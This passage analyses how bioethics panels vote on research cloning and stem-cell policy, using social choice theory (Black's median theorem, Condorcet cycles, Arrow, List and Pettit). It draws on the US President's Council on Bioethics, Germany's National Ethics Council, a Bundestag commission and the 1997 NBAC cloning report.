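Under a two-thirds rule, an option needs twelve of the seventeen votes, and the moratorium never gets more than ten. If no option reaches twelve, the result depends on the law already in force. In 2002 a deadlock would have left private research cloning legal in most states and largely unregulated, which neither of the council's proposals recommended. In a country that already banned research cloning, the same deadlock would keep the ban.

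A panel can also apply the two-thirds rule to one side only. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this unequal treatment may be justified when there is a presumption in favour of one alternative, such as the presumption of innocence in a trial. In this example, the research stays forbidden if the panel needs twelve votes to recommend permission, but goes ahead if it needs twelve to recommend any prohibition. Requiring a large majority is therefore cautious only if the default is the less dangerous outcome, and panel members may disagree about which outcome that is.

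### Why the middle option tends to win

A general theorem explains why the moratorium won its one-to-one votes. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, published it in 1948. In *Duncan Black*, a set of university slides, Vlek states that a committee will adopt the median motion if all voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, in either direction. The median motion is the favourite of the member in the middle.

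The middle member's favourite option wins a majority against any other. If the seventeen members are ordered from most permissive to most restrictive, the ninth is in the middle, with eight on each side. When the ninth member's favourite is put against a more restrictive option, the ninth votes for the favourite, and so do the eight more permissive members, because the other option is further from what each of them wants. That makes at least nine of the seventeen votes. Against a more permissive option, the eight more restrictive members vote with the ninth for the same reason.

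The three council members who favoured a moratorium held the eighth, ninth and tenth places, but one such member would have been enough for it to win. If eight members had favoured permission, eight a ban and one a moratorium, the moratorium would have beaten each alternative nine to eight. The moratorium wins whenever fewer than nine members favour permission and fewer than nine favour a ban, however few like the moratorium best.

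A moratorium tends to be the middle option because it forbids the activity for now but leaves open allowing it later. If neither committed supporters nor committed opponents have a majority on the panel, the moratorium is the median option, even if hardly any members wanted it at the start. The expiry rule also matters. Supporters of research may not vote for a moratorium that continues by default because they see it as almost a ban, and opponents may not vote for one that lapses by default because they see it as delayed permission.

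The theorem also applies to the length of a halt, with permission as zero years and a permanent ban as an unlimited number. Seven members want zero and seven want no limit, so the median is the middle preference of the other three. If those three want two, four and five years, four years beats any other length in a one-to-one vote, provided that members prefer lengths closer to their own. A ban supporter who settles for fifty years instead of a permanent ban does not change the result, because the median is still four years.

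Black's theorem needs all the options to lie on one line, and they may not when members disagree about more than one thing. A halt to research cloning can vary in length and also in scope, such as whether it covers private laboratories or embryos that researchers create by ordinary fertilisation. A member might accept a longer halt in exchange for a narrower one. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's result does not extend to choices with more than one dimension. As a partial substitute, they show that under conditions they specify, no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite if 64% of the vote is required, which would be eleven votes on a panel of seventeen. Members may therefore be able to keep amending a proposal indefinitely under simple majority rule, but a somewhat higher threshold can stop the amendments.

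Discussion may help a panel agree on how to order the options along one line. Some political theorists think deliberation leads people to agree about what the issue is, even if they still disagree about the answer. Researchers who compared participants' preferences before and after discussion in deliberative polls found results consistent with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds that the idea needs more evidence. The council's debates gave some reason for doubt, because its members disagreed about whether strict regulation amounted to a moratorium, and therefore about the order of the options.

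### When no option beats the others

Suppose instead that a panel has three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permission | Pause | Ban |
| B | Pause | Ban | Permission |
| C | Ban | Permission | Pause |

Groups A and C prefer permission to a pause, groups A and B prefer a pause to a ban, and groups B and C prefer a ban to permission. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is consistent. Whatever the panel recommends, two-thirds of its members would prefer another option.

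Group C causes the problem, because its members support a ban but rank a pause last. Someone could hold this view for at least two reasons. Sandel argued in June that a moratorium implies that the practice may prove acceptable later, and a member who agrees might prefer to lose the vote and keep the moral objection clear. A member might also fear that a moratorium would lapse and leave the research unregulated, while permission under a strict law would restrict it for as long as the law lasted. Some supporters of research might rank a pause last too. A laboratory can plan for permission, and it can respond to a permanent ban by moving abroad or changing subjects, but it is hard to keep a research team together through a halt that legislators might renew.

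On the 2002 council, a few such members could have changed the result. If two of the seven ban supporters had ranked the moratorium last, permission would have beaten it nine to eight. If at least two of the three moratorium supporters had also ranked a ban second, the ban would have beaten permission, creating a cycle. If all three had instead ranked permission second, permission would have beaten both rivals, and the two ban supporters would have helped their second choice win. There is little sign that any of the seven ranked the moratorium last, since all of them seem to have signed the moratorium proposal.

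A panel can often rule out a cycle without testing whether all preferences are single-peaked. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that majority votes cannot cycle if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A panel choosing between permission, a moratorium and a ban therefore only has to ask whether anyone would rank the moratorium last. If nobody would, one of the three options will win or tie every one-to-one vote.

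No other voting rule removes the difficulty completely. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The method should accept any set of individual rankings and produce a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's preference between two options should depend only on how members rank those two. No single member should always get their way. Majority votes between pairs of options can produce cycles. Points systems avoid cycles, but the result between two options can change when a member moves a third option up or down. The conflict arises only for some sets of rankings, so it is less serious for a small panel than it may seem. On the assumptions above, the council's rankings do not produce a cycle under majority voting.

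### Voting on the reasons instead of the policy

So far the members have voted on policies. A panel could instead vote on the reasons for a policy and let its answers determine the recommendation. The two methods can produce different recommendations even when every member is consistent.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase. But each condition has the support of two employees, so if they vote on the conditions instead, the company buys the device.

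The council could have run into the same problem. Suppose its chairman had asked two separate questions, whether research cloning was acceptable in principle and whether the safeguards were ready, and had agreed that research would proceed if the answer to both was yes. Assume the seven permission supporters would say yes to both, and the three moratorium supporters would accept the principle but not the safeguards. The seven ban supporters would reject the principle, but two of them might still think a register and criminal penalties would be enough to stop anyone from implanting a cloned embryo.

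| Members | Acceptable in principle? | Safeguards ready? | Proceed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 for a moratorium | Yes | No | No |
| 2 for a ban | No | Yes | No |
| 5 for a ban | No | No | No |
| **Yes votes** | **10** | **9** | **7** |

Both conditions pass, so the panel would recommend that research proceed. In a direct vote, however, members would choose "not now" by ten to seven. The results differ because the two conditions pass with different majorities, and only the seven members who support permission belong to both.

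This example depends on at least two ban supporters thinking that the safeguards are ready. With fewer, that condition fails and the two procedures agree. Disagreement between the procedures would have been less likely on the actual council, because some of the seven permission supporters wanted strict regulations before any research began. For each of them who said that the safeguards were not yet ready, another ban supporter would have had to say that they were. Several members also thought that a law against implanting cloned embryos would be unenforceable, so it isn't clear that enough ban supporters would have said this.

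It is hard to say which procedure is better. If a panel has to give reasons, voting on the conditions ensures that a majority supports every reason. It also lets the panel give a clear answer to a government that later asks what would change its mind. But ban supporters' votes on safeguards then help to permit research that they consider wrong. List and Pettit note that members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is certain that the research must not proceed may doubt one of the conditions because of that certainty, instead of using the conditions to decide whether the research should proceed.

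Voting on conditions has another advantage when a condition is a matter of fact. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if a question has a correct answer, each voter has a better than even chance of getting it right, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be correct than any one of them. If seventeen members each have a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 80% of the time. The theorem could apply to whether a register would detect stolen embryos. It is less clear that it applies to whether embryos may be created for research, since people disagree about whether that question has a correct answer and who is better than chance at finding it. Independence is also doubtful on a panel whose members have read the same briefing papers and spent months trying to persuade each other.

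List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. If a procedure accepts any consistent judgments from members, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike, it can't guarantee that the group's own judgments will be complete and consistent. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could settle the conditions first and accept whatever follows, let the chairman resolve contradictions, or require a large majority for every judgment. With three connected propositions, as here, a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but that means twelve votes, and none of the council's answers would have more than ten. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on near-agreement would get little done.

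List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox also disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no. The median member then agrees with the majority on every question. The council meets this condition if no ban supporter thinks the safeguards are ready. Its median member would accept research cloning in principle, consider the safeguards unready and say "not now", and so would the council. Voting on the conditions then gives a consistent result, a moratorium, which also wins a direct vote.

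### Setting the agenda and voting strategically

A chairman who decides the order of voting can sometimes decide the result. In the panel with three equal groups, a majority prefers permission to a pause, a pause to a ban, and a ban to permission. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. For example, if the first vote is between permission and a pause, permission wins and then loses to the ban. A chairman who knows the members' rankings can therefore get any of the three results without hiding anything or breaking a rule.

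This power is much weaker if there is a Condorcet winner. With the council's rankings, the moratorium wins whatever the order of the votes, provided that members vote honestly and the moratorium is on the list. Leaving it off would have been more effective than changing the order, because the council would then have had to choose between permission and a ban, and the three moratorium supporters would have decided the outcome. Kass's list included the moratorium, so members could reject both extremes.

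Members can also influence the result by voting against their real preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always names one winner and has at least three possible winners is open to such strategic voting in some situation, unless one member always dictates the result. Majority rule between two options avoids this problem, because a member gains nothing by voting for the option they like less.

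Under the points rule, panel members can change the result by misreporting their rankings, but this can backfire. In the earlier panel with nine permission supporters, the moratorium won by 20 points to 18. If three of the nine pretend to rank the moratorium last, it drops to 17 points, the ban rises to 16 and permission wins with 18. The same tactic fails on the 7–3–7 council. If three of the seven permission supporters pretend to rank the moratorium last, all three options tie at 17. If four do, the ban, their least preferred option, wins with 18.

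Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median member's favourite is immune to strategic voting when preferences are single-peaked, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A ban supporter is already on the restrictive side of the median, so claiming a more extreme view changes nothing, and claiming a more permissive one can only move the median away from a ban. But this works only if members submit single-peaked rankings, and a panel that holds ordinary votes cannot force them to.

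For instance, suppose that the three moratorium supporters rank a ban second, and that the panel first votes between permission and the moratorium, then between the winner and a ban. If everyone votes honestly, the moratorium wins both votes. But if two ban supporters vote for permission in the first round, the moratorium loses nine to eight, and the ban then beats permission ten to seven. If the two are wrong about the moratorium supporters, and they actually rank permission second, permission wins the final vote instead. If the permission supporters see what is happening, two of them can block the tactic by voting for the moratorium in the first round, since they prefer it to a ban.

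The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that strategic voting may be rare because people seldom know enough about others' preferences. The argument is more convincing for a national election than for a panel, because the council's members had discussed cloning for months and heard each other's views on the options before they signed anything.

Not all strategic voting is dishonest. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish misrepresentation from voting for a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner. Under an elimination rule, three of the seven ban supporters could have named the moratorium as their first choice, leaving four votes for the ban, six for the moratorium and seven for permission. The ban would have been eliminated, and the moratorium would then have won ten to seven. The ban supporters on the council did something similar when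 they signed the moratorium proposal instead of writing their own. With a third proposal, the council would have divided 7–3–7 again, and no proposal would have had a majority.

### What ten votes for a moratorium reveal

A vote of ten to seven for a moratorium over permission shows that ten members would rather halt the research than allow it now. It doesn't show how many of them wanted the halt to be temporary, because the score would be the same if all ten liked a moratorium best or if all ten wanted a permanent ban that was not on the ballot.

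A second vote, between the moratorium and a ban, would distinguish these cases. If all ten liked the moratorium best, it would beat a ban seventeen to zero, since the permission supporters would vote for it too. If all ten wanted a ban, the moratorium would lose ten to seven. Under the assumptions above, the moratorium would win ten to seven on the council. When preferences are single-peaked, the number of members who like the moratorium best equals its total votes in the two contests minus the size of the panel, which for the council is ten plus ten minus seventeen, or three.

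The council's table of first choices showed that number directly, but neither vote showed what would happen when the moratorium ended. If nobody changed their mind in four years, seven members would want to extend the prohibition, seven would want to start the research, and the three in the middle would decide again.

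## What happened when German panels voted on several options?

Each member of the President's Council on Bioethics signed only one proposal in July 2002. Seven months earlier, Germany's National Ethics Council (Nationaler Ethikrat) had let its members back more than one option. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had appointed the German council, whose twenty-five members included biologists, physicians, lawyers, philosophers, two bishops and a former federal minister.

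The council took up the import of human embryonic stem cells first. Researchers obtain these cells by destroying an embryo a few days old, which Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbids. The Act did not address importing cells already obtained abroad. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, the country's main research funder, was about to decide whether to fund a project using imported cells, and the council asked it to wait until early December 2001. The council then wrote its opinion in a few months, despite misgivings about the short time.

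### The four options of 2001

Members had to consider whether it was acceptable to destroy embryos for their cells, and whether it was acceptable to import cells from embryos that others had destroyed. A member could reject the first and accept the second, because if researchers abroad had made a cell line for their own purposes, a German laboratory's order did not cause the embryo's death. Opponents of import answered that German demand could lead to the destruction of more embryos abroad, and that it was inconsistent to protect embryos at home while using cells from embryos destroyed elsewhere. Supporters replied that, by this reasoning, Germany would also have to refuse any future medicine that foreign scientists developed with such cells, which nobody expected it to do.

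The Nationaler Ethikrat's *Zum Import menschlicher embryonaler Stammzellen* (2001), its opinion on the subject, combined the answers into four options:

| Option | Import | View of obtaining the cells | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allowed for three years, under conditions | Acceptable with surplus embryos, in Germany too | 9 |
| B | Allowed for three years, under the same conditions | Not stated | 15, including the 9 |
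| C | Refused for now, with questions to settle by the end of 2004 | Not stated | 10 |
| D | Refused | Wrong in principle | 4, all of whom also backed C |

A and B set strict conditions for both private and publicly funded laboratories. The cells had to come from an embryo that a clinic had created for a couple who wanted a child and that could no longer be used for a pregnancy. The couple had to give informed consent and could not be paid. The cell line had to exist before the German researchers applied to use it, and be independent of their project. A public register would record it, and an ethics commission would have to approve each project. Researchers also had to show that they had done the necessary animal work and that other human cells could not answer their question.

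Option C was the moratorium. Its supporters wanted the government to fund research on adult stem cells to find out whether they could replace embryonic ones. They also wanted it to compare ways of regulating imports and examine why fertility clinics produced surplus embryos. Parliament would then have to make an explicit decision. Much of this work would have prepared for imports, including criteria for acceptable cells and an authority to supervise them. The four supporters of option D considered every import wrong and so had no use for such criteria, but they also backed C. In Washington, Gilbert Meilaender similarly supported a moratorium although he opposed all human cloning.

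Options B and C were closer than the labels "permission" and "moratorium" suggest. B proposed a new assessment after three years, and C called for its questions to be answered at almost the same time, by the end of 2004. The options differed on what German laboratories could do until then. Neither fully specified what would happen if its deadline passed. B did not say whether imports would have to stop if nobody carried out the new assessment. Under C, the refusal would presumably have continued until Parliament decided, but imports were legal at the time, so someone would first have had to forbid them or stop paying for them.

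### Counting the same members differently

Fifteen and ten add up to twenty-five, so each member seems to have chosen either B or C. The council therefore held, in effect, a yes-or-no vote on importing cells now, and members with a firm view about embryos could also choose A or D. The vote resembled approval voting, in which members back every option they find acceptable and the option with the most support wins. Nobody reported whether any supporters of B would also have accepted C, or the reverse.

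If each member had instead cast a single vote for the most committed option they backed, A would have had nine votes, B six, C six and D four. A would have led, although sixteen of the twenty-five members had not endorsed it. The import policy would have been the same as under B, but the government would have received a different message, because A also implied that it was defensible for German researchers to obtain stem cells from surplus embryos themselves. This was forbidden, and the council had said it had not reached a conclusion about it.

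If the members are ordered from most permissive to most restrictive, A's supporters hold places one to nine and those who backed only B hold places ten to fifteen. The median member, the thirteenth, therefore backed B. Three of these fifteen members would have had to switch to C to move the median there.

The result under an elimination rule would have been less predictable. D would have dropped out first, and its four votes would have gone to C, giving C ten. B would have dropped out next, and its six supporters would have decided between A and C. If at least four of them had preferred A, which had the same import rules as B, A would have won by at least thirteen to twelve. If at least three had preferred C because they did not want to approve of destroying embryos, the moratorium, C, would have won.

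By reporting the overlapping votes, the council avoided this problem and showed that at least nine supporters of import had no objection to obtaining the cells, while at least four opponents objected on principle. But the count does not show the other twelve members' views on the central moral question. Some of the six who backed only B may have thought it wrong to destroy embryos but acceptable to use cells that already existed. Others may have been undecided, or wanted to wait for the longer opinion the council had promised on the subject. The Nationaler Ethikrat also listed its members without recording how each had voted, so the public could not ask individual members to explain their votes.

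According to the text, all the members agreed that using early embryos for arbitrary purposes would violate human dignity, and that economic considerations should carry no weight if the research was unacceptable on ethical and constitutional grounds. They also agreed that less controversial research with other stem cells deserved strong support. These points did little to help Parliament decide, because supporters of both B and C could accept them.

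### A parliamentary commission and the Stem Cell Act

The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, had its own advisers on the same question, a commission on law and ethics in modern medicine that it had set up in March 2000 with members of parliament and outside experts. The commission adopted its second interim report on 12 November 2001 with one vote against and three abstentions (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zweiter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Recht und Ethik der modernen Medizin*, 2001). Members disagreed about imports, but the text they approved set out both sides.

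The commission agreed that nobody should destroy embryos for research and that the Embryo Protection Act should remain as strict as it was. On imports, members put their names to two lines of argument. The commission labelled these A and B, but they do not correspond to the council's options with the same letters. The first, with twenty-six names, rejected imports and asked Parliament and the government to use every means of preventing them. The second, with twelve, would tolerate imports under narrow conditions. These are not vote totals, because the lists include substitute members and three people, all Green members of parliament, appear on both.

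A person can reject imports and also tolerate them without contradiction. The Deutscher Bundestag report describes opponents who would accept tightly regulated imports as the lesser evil if a ban proved legally impossible. Three people signed both lists, which is a rough way of giving a first and a second choice. Another twenty-three signed only the rejection, and nine signed only the toleration.

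Legal doubts influenced the commission's options more than the council's. The German constitution protects freedom of research and does not let Parliament restrict it by ordinary legislation, so only another constitutional value can limit it. The commission accepted that imported cells were not embryos and had no rights of their own, and that the embryos they came from were already dead. A ban would therefore have to rest on the constitution's general commitment to human life and dignity, or on the danger that imports would lead to more destruction. As a precedent, the commission noted that the law already restricted animal experiments although animals had no constitutional rights. But it could not settle whether a complete ban would hold up legally, and European law added to the uncertainty.

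The commission's supporters of limited imports were also more restrictive than the council's. They would have allowed only existing cell lines, with a cut-off date like the one President Bush had set on 9 August 2001 for federally funded research in the United States. They thought this removed the main moral objection, since no German order could then give anyone abroad a reason to destroy another embryo. The council members who favoured imports had considered a cut-off date and thought it made little sense. They argued that German demand would be too small to influence foreign laboratories, which would go on creating new lines for their own reasons, for example to grow them without animal substances. A cut-off date, in their view, would only deny German researchers these improved lines.

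The council never voted on a cut-off date as a separate option. If all ten supporters of C had preferred a cut-off date to B, it would have needed only three of the fifteen import supporters for a majority over B. The opinion suggests that three of them would not have switched, but the members might have discussed a cut-off date longer if the list of options had been different.

On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag considered several motions and chose a compromise that allowed limited imports of human embryonic stem cells. The Stem Cell Act that followed prohibits importing and using these cells in principle. It makes an exception for important research on cell lines that existed abroad before a cut-off date, originally 1 January 2002, if the authorities approve the project. Opponents of embryo research kept the prohibition as the rule and got an assurance that Germany would not create demand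 for more embryos, while researchers got access to some cells.

The cut-off date limited which cells qualified, not how long the permission lasted. Parliament adopted neither the three-year limit in the council's option B nor the 2004 deadline in option C, so the Act did not require a new decision at any particular time. A compromise like this can satisfy both sides at first but suit researchers less each year, as laboratories elsewhere develop better cell lines. Lawmakers could amend the date, but that would weaken the assurance to opponents.

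### Three positions on research cloning

By 2004 the council had changed its procedure. It announced in an August press release that it would not vote on its opinion about cloning, and that members would instead sign whichever position they supported (Nationaler Ethikrat, 2004). It had done the same the year before in an opinion on genetic testing. The public would know who held which view, but nobody would have to choose between the final options.

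Everyone on the council opposed reproductive cloning. On research cloning, the Nationaler Ethikrat's *Klonen zu Fortpflanzungszwecken und Klonen zu biomedizinischen Forschungszwecken* (2004), published that September, printed three positions:

| Position | Signatories | May researchers create cloned embryos? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No, the prohibition should remain | Nothing that science might discover |
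| B | 12 | Yes, with state regulation and approval of each project | The conditions include prior animal studies and protection for egg donors |
| C | 5 | Not at present | Concrete treatments would require a new assessment |

Three members signed none of them: Eckhard Nagel, Martin Lohse and Christiane Woopen.

Supporters of position A, including the Catholic bishop Gebhard Fürst and the former minister Hans-Jochen Vogel, argued much as Robert George had in Washington. They held that an embryo has full human dignity and a right to life from the moment the nucleus enters the egg, and that any later starting point would be arbitrary. They considered it worse to create embryos in order to destroy them than to use surplus embryos from fertility treatment, whose creators had at least intended a pregnancy.

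The twelve supporters of position B rejected this. They replied that a heap of sand has no exact beginning but still differs from a few grains, and that the law can draw a line in a gradual process without being arbitrary. Like Michael Gazzaniga, they argued from the formation of twins, and they added that an acorn can become an oak but is not one yet. They agreed with the American minority that uncertainty about medical benefits was a reason to do the research. They answered the worry that someone might implant a cloned embryo by saying that societies punish the misuse of knives without banning them.

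Position C had the support of four women and the council's chairman, the lawyer Spiros Simitis. They also objected to using embryos as mere instruments, but much of their argument concerned the state of the science and the women who would have to supply eggs. In a South Korean experiment published earlier that year, researchers reported using 242 eggs from sixteen women to produce a single stem-cell line, a success rate below 0.5% per egg. The five doubted that such a method could ever treat common diseases. They feared that poor women would sell their eggs, that nobody could check whether the women had consented freely, and that cloned cells might carry defects. They also pointed out that animal studies and adult stem cells had not been exhausted. (The Korean result turned out to be false. The journal Science retracted the paper in 2006, after investigators found that the team had fabricated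 data. This strengthened the doubts about the method, but did nothing to settle the moral dispute.)

The Nationaler Ethikrat also considered an idea like William Hurlbut's, altering the cell beforehand so that it could never develop into a child. Supporters of B thought this would remove the problem, because something that cannot develop is not an embryo. Supporters of A thought scientists would simply have made an embryo with a very short life. Such a technical solution may not end the dispute, because it depends on agreement about what an embryo is. Supporters of C pointed out that nobody could directly test whether the cell could develop without implanting it in a woman. If researchers treated every doubtful case as an embryo, they might eventually have to protect almost any manipulated human cell. C's supporters therefore suggested looking at whether an experiment used eggs taken from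 women.

### One sentence and the words "at present"

Despite the differences between the three positions, the council added a one-sentence joint recommendation that Germany should not permit research cloning "at present" (*gegenwärtig*). The wording is close to that of position C, which only five members had signed. The twelve members who favoured regulated permission outnumbered the ten who had signed A or C.

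Baureithel's critical article *Dass wir eins und dreifach sind*, published that October, called this outcome a minor sensation because observers had expected a majority of the chancellor's council to endorse research cloning. She wrote that most members actually favoured it, but twelve of twenty-five is one short of a majority, so the majority position depended on the three members who had signed nothing. If at least one of them leaned towards permission, it had majority support and the median member was in B. If all three leaned the other way, "not at present" was the median position and would have won a direct vote by thirteen to twelve. The council did not take that vote, and Baureithel counted the three as abstentions.

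Wolfgang van den Daele, a sociologist who had signed position B, publicly described the compromise recommendation as a political signal meant to calm a heated debate. He said that the supporters of research cloning had joined it against their own better judgment and interests, to set an example of how to reach decisions.

Baureithel doubted that their motives were so selfless. She thought the decisive words were "at present", which allowed members who favoured the research to put off a decision. If foreign scientists produced spectacular cures, these members could support cloning once public opinion had shifted, and if the method failed, they would have lost nothing by waiting. She also mentioned a rumour that the council was protecting its image before the government decided on its renewal the following spring, but thought the rumour unfair to the supporters of cloning.

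The criticism is fair, because the council's sentence left out most of what a government would need in order to act on it. It gave no date or condition for ending the refusal, so the council had recommended a pause but not a moratorium in the strict sense. The three groups would have given incompatible answers about what would have to change. Supporters of Position A would have said that no discovery could justify research cloning. Supporters of C would have wanted evidence of real treatments, and even then would only have reconsidered the conflict between the rights involved. Most supporters of B would presumably have asked for regulations, licences and animal studies. The sentence also omitted the need for legislation. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Embryo Protection Act already covered research cloning, and all three groups wanted Parliament to write clearer rules, though each wanted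 different ones.

It is less fair to the opinion as a whole. The council printed the positions at length, with the signatories' names, before the joint recommendation, so a reader of the full text could see the division more clearly than in 2001. But politicians and newspapers mostly quote recommendations, so the joint recommendation counted for more than the twelve signatures as Germany prepared to return to United Nations negotiations over a cloning convention. In early 2003 the Bundestag had asked the government to seek a worldwide ban on every form of human cloning, but according to Baureithel the government had taken a softer line on cloning for research because it expected this to win wider agreement. After September, she noted, the government could no longer cite its own council in support.

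The compromise at least ruled out immediate permission, which the three positions alone would not have done. It is harder to say whether twelve members were right to give up their preferred policy in exchange, which depends partly on how much they gave up. The conditions in position B were not yet in place, so researchers could not have started that autumn under B either. But B would have committed Germany to allowing the research once the rules existed, as option 3 would have done in the United States, while the joint recommendation did not commit Germany to anything.

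### Asking questions in sequence

Both opinions presented members with finished positions that combined a policy with reasons. Another method is to break a position into a sequence of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. The German Ethics Council, which succeeded the National Ethics Council, used such a decision tree in its May 2019 opinion on germline editing. Members who disagree on an early question may still reach the same conclusion, and the tree shows where they disagreed.

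The three positions of 2004 can be rearranged as a tree of questions. The first would be whether researchers may ever create a cloned embryo in order to use it up. Going by the signatures, ten members would answer no and twelve yes. The next question for the ten would be whether proven treatments could reopen the matter, and they would split five to five. The next question for the twelve would be whether the regulations and preliminary studies were ready. The National Ethics Council never published an answer to this last question, although it matters most for interpreting the joint recommendation. If the twelve thought the preparations were incomplete, "not at present" followed from their own view. If they thought research could begin as soon as Parliament passed a law, joining the recommendation was a concession.

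A decision tree would also have supplied the information missing from the 2001 count. Members would first have had to say whether obtaining stem cells from surplus embryos was acceptable, and then whether Germany should allow imports. The twelve who backed only B or only C would have had to answer the first question or openly decline to. Some members might have resented this, because B and C appealed partly by letting people with different beliefs about embryos support the same policy.

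The order of the questions matters, however, because asking about immediate policy first can make disagreement about the principle seem unnecessary to discuss. If the 2004 council had begun by asking whether Germany should permit research cloning immediately, all of its members could have answered no, and the discussion might have ended there. Asking about the principle first brings out the disagreement.

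Later branches also include fewer members. In the 2001 figures, nine of the fifteen supporters of import accepted the destruction of surplus embryos, a majority of that branch but only nine of the panel's twenty-five members. A newspaper could accurately report that "most members who reached this question" accepted it and still mislead readers. A panel can avoid this by reporting the count at every branch out of its whole membership.

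Members who leave the tree early also miss later questions they may know a good deal about. Someone who rejects research cloning on principle, for example, is never asked whether egg donors would be safe. The panel could ask every member every question, including hypothetical ones, such as whether the safeguards would suffice if the research were acceptable. But this has the same drawback as voting on conditions, and some opponents would reasonably refuse to answer.

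Some disagreements make no difference to the policy. The twelve who signed position B in 2004 disagreed about whether a cloned embryo has the same status as one from an egg and a sperm. Some thought it did not, because scientists had copied an existing set of genes and never intended a birth. Others thought the origin irrelevant and relied on the general arguments about early embryos. Both groups supported regulated research, so a decision tree designed only to reach a recommendation could leave the question out. But a government that later had to decide about embryos from fertility clinics would have wanted to know how many held each view, which the opinion did not include.

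A tree of separate questions might have been more useful to the three members who signed nothing in 2004 than a choice of complete positions. A member who accepted one group's moral argument and another's scientific doubts could not sign any text without adopting something they disagreed with. With separate questions, that member could have answered the ones they had a view on and left the others blank.

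## How do panels that seek consensus deal with calls for a moratorium?

Many panels publish only a text that no member formally opposes, and a reader usually can't tell how many members wanted something stricter or looser. By contrast, when Germany's National Ethics Council recommended against research cloning in 2004, it first printed its members' separate positions with their names.

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, publish consensus study reports. The front matter of their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) defines such a report as an expert committee's agreed view on its assigned task, typically with findings, conclusions and recommendations.

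Usually the staff or a few members write a draft, the others object to particular passages, and the drafters try to reword them to meet the objections. They can narrow the subject, weaken a verb, add a phrase such as "at this time", or describe a disputed opinion as one that some people hold. They can also recommend more discussion or leave the matter out. In 2025 the members of IUCN, a union of governments and conservation groups, considered a motion for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. One draft, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, has an alternative title in square brackets that begins "Precautionary deferment of the release". The alternative drops the word "moratorium" and would defer only the release of engineered organisms, not the engineering itself.

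The same opinions can also produce a different result under consensus than under a vote. Suppose three members are discussing how long a halt should last. One would accept up to five years, another wants at least four, and the third would accept between three and ten. They can agree on four or five years. If a fourth member who opposes any halt joins, no length is acceptable to everyone. A majority could still choose four years by three votes to one, but a consensus panel has to leave the number out. All four might then accept a sentence such as "it would be irresponsible to proceed at present", which the fourth reads as a comment on the state of the technology and the others read as a prohibition.

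If members can't agree on a text, the existing law continues. Members who are content with that law can therefore hold out for the wording they want, while those who dislike it have more reason to give way.

### Reproductive cloning in 1997

On 23 February 1997 the *Observer* reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within days President Clinton banned federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, chaired by Princeton University's president, Harold Shapiro, ninety days to report. Its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), reached him on 9 June, about two weeks late.

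The commissioners began by narrowing the question. They recognised that any attempt to clone a person starts with creating an embryo, and that embryo research was already controversial. But they thought cloning embryos for research raised no new ethical issue, whereas the birth of a child genetically identical to an existing person did. They therefore considered only embryos that someone would implant to have a child. Two weeks before the report came out, commissioners told BioCentury that they would take care not to restrict animal cloning or the development of therapies (*Winnowing down the focus on cloning*, 1997).

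The members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission then reached a consensus based on safety. In the final chapter, *Recommendations of the Commission*, they concluded that it was "at this time" morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child by cloning, because the technique was unsafe. They also discussed psychological harm to the children, damage to family life, eugenics, and the danger of treating people as objects, but thought these concerns needed more discussion. They left it "an open question" whether the country should eventually permit cloning or ban it for good.

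Safety was a useful ground for prohibiting cloning because people who disagreed on the other arguments could accept it. Those who thought cloning wrong in itself could agree that it was also dangerous, and so could those who believed in a right to have children by any method, because the National Bioethics Advisory Commission argued that the danger might justify a prohibition even if cloning fell under a fundamental right to procreate. A prohibition based on human dignity would have forced the commissioners to settle that dispute.

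Basing the prohibition on safety also limited what the commission could recommend, because that reason would no longer apply once the technique was safe. The commission asked Congress for a law that would expire after three to five years, with a report on the science and the ethics before then. If a ban was ever lifted, it wanted the technique used first in research trials, with independent review and informed consent. It recommended continued public deliberation on the moral questions that would remain once safety concerns had "been addressed".

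The commissioners wrote that "different ethical and religious perspectives and traditions" were divided over the morality of cloning, but they did not say how many commissioners would have banned it even if it were safe. Knowing this would have helped Congress guess what a later commission might advise.

Clinton proposed a bill on the day he received the report. The draft in his Domestic Policy Council's files had a five-year limit and required the commission to advise after four and a half years on whether to continue the prohibition. In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, Clinton (1997) said the commission had unanimously concluded that cloning a person was both unsafe and morally unacceptable. This was accurate, but it separated the moral judgment from the safety finding on which the commission had based it.

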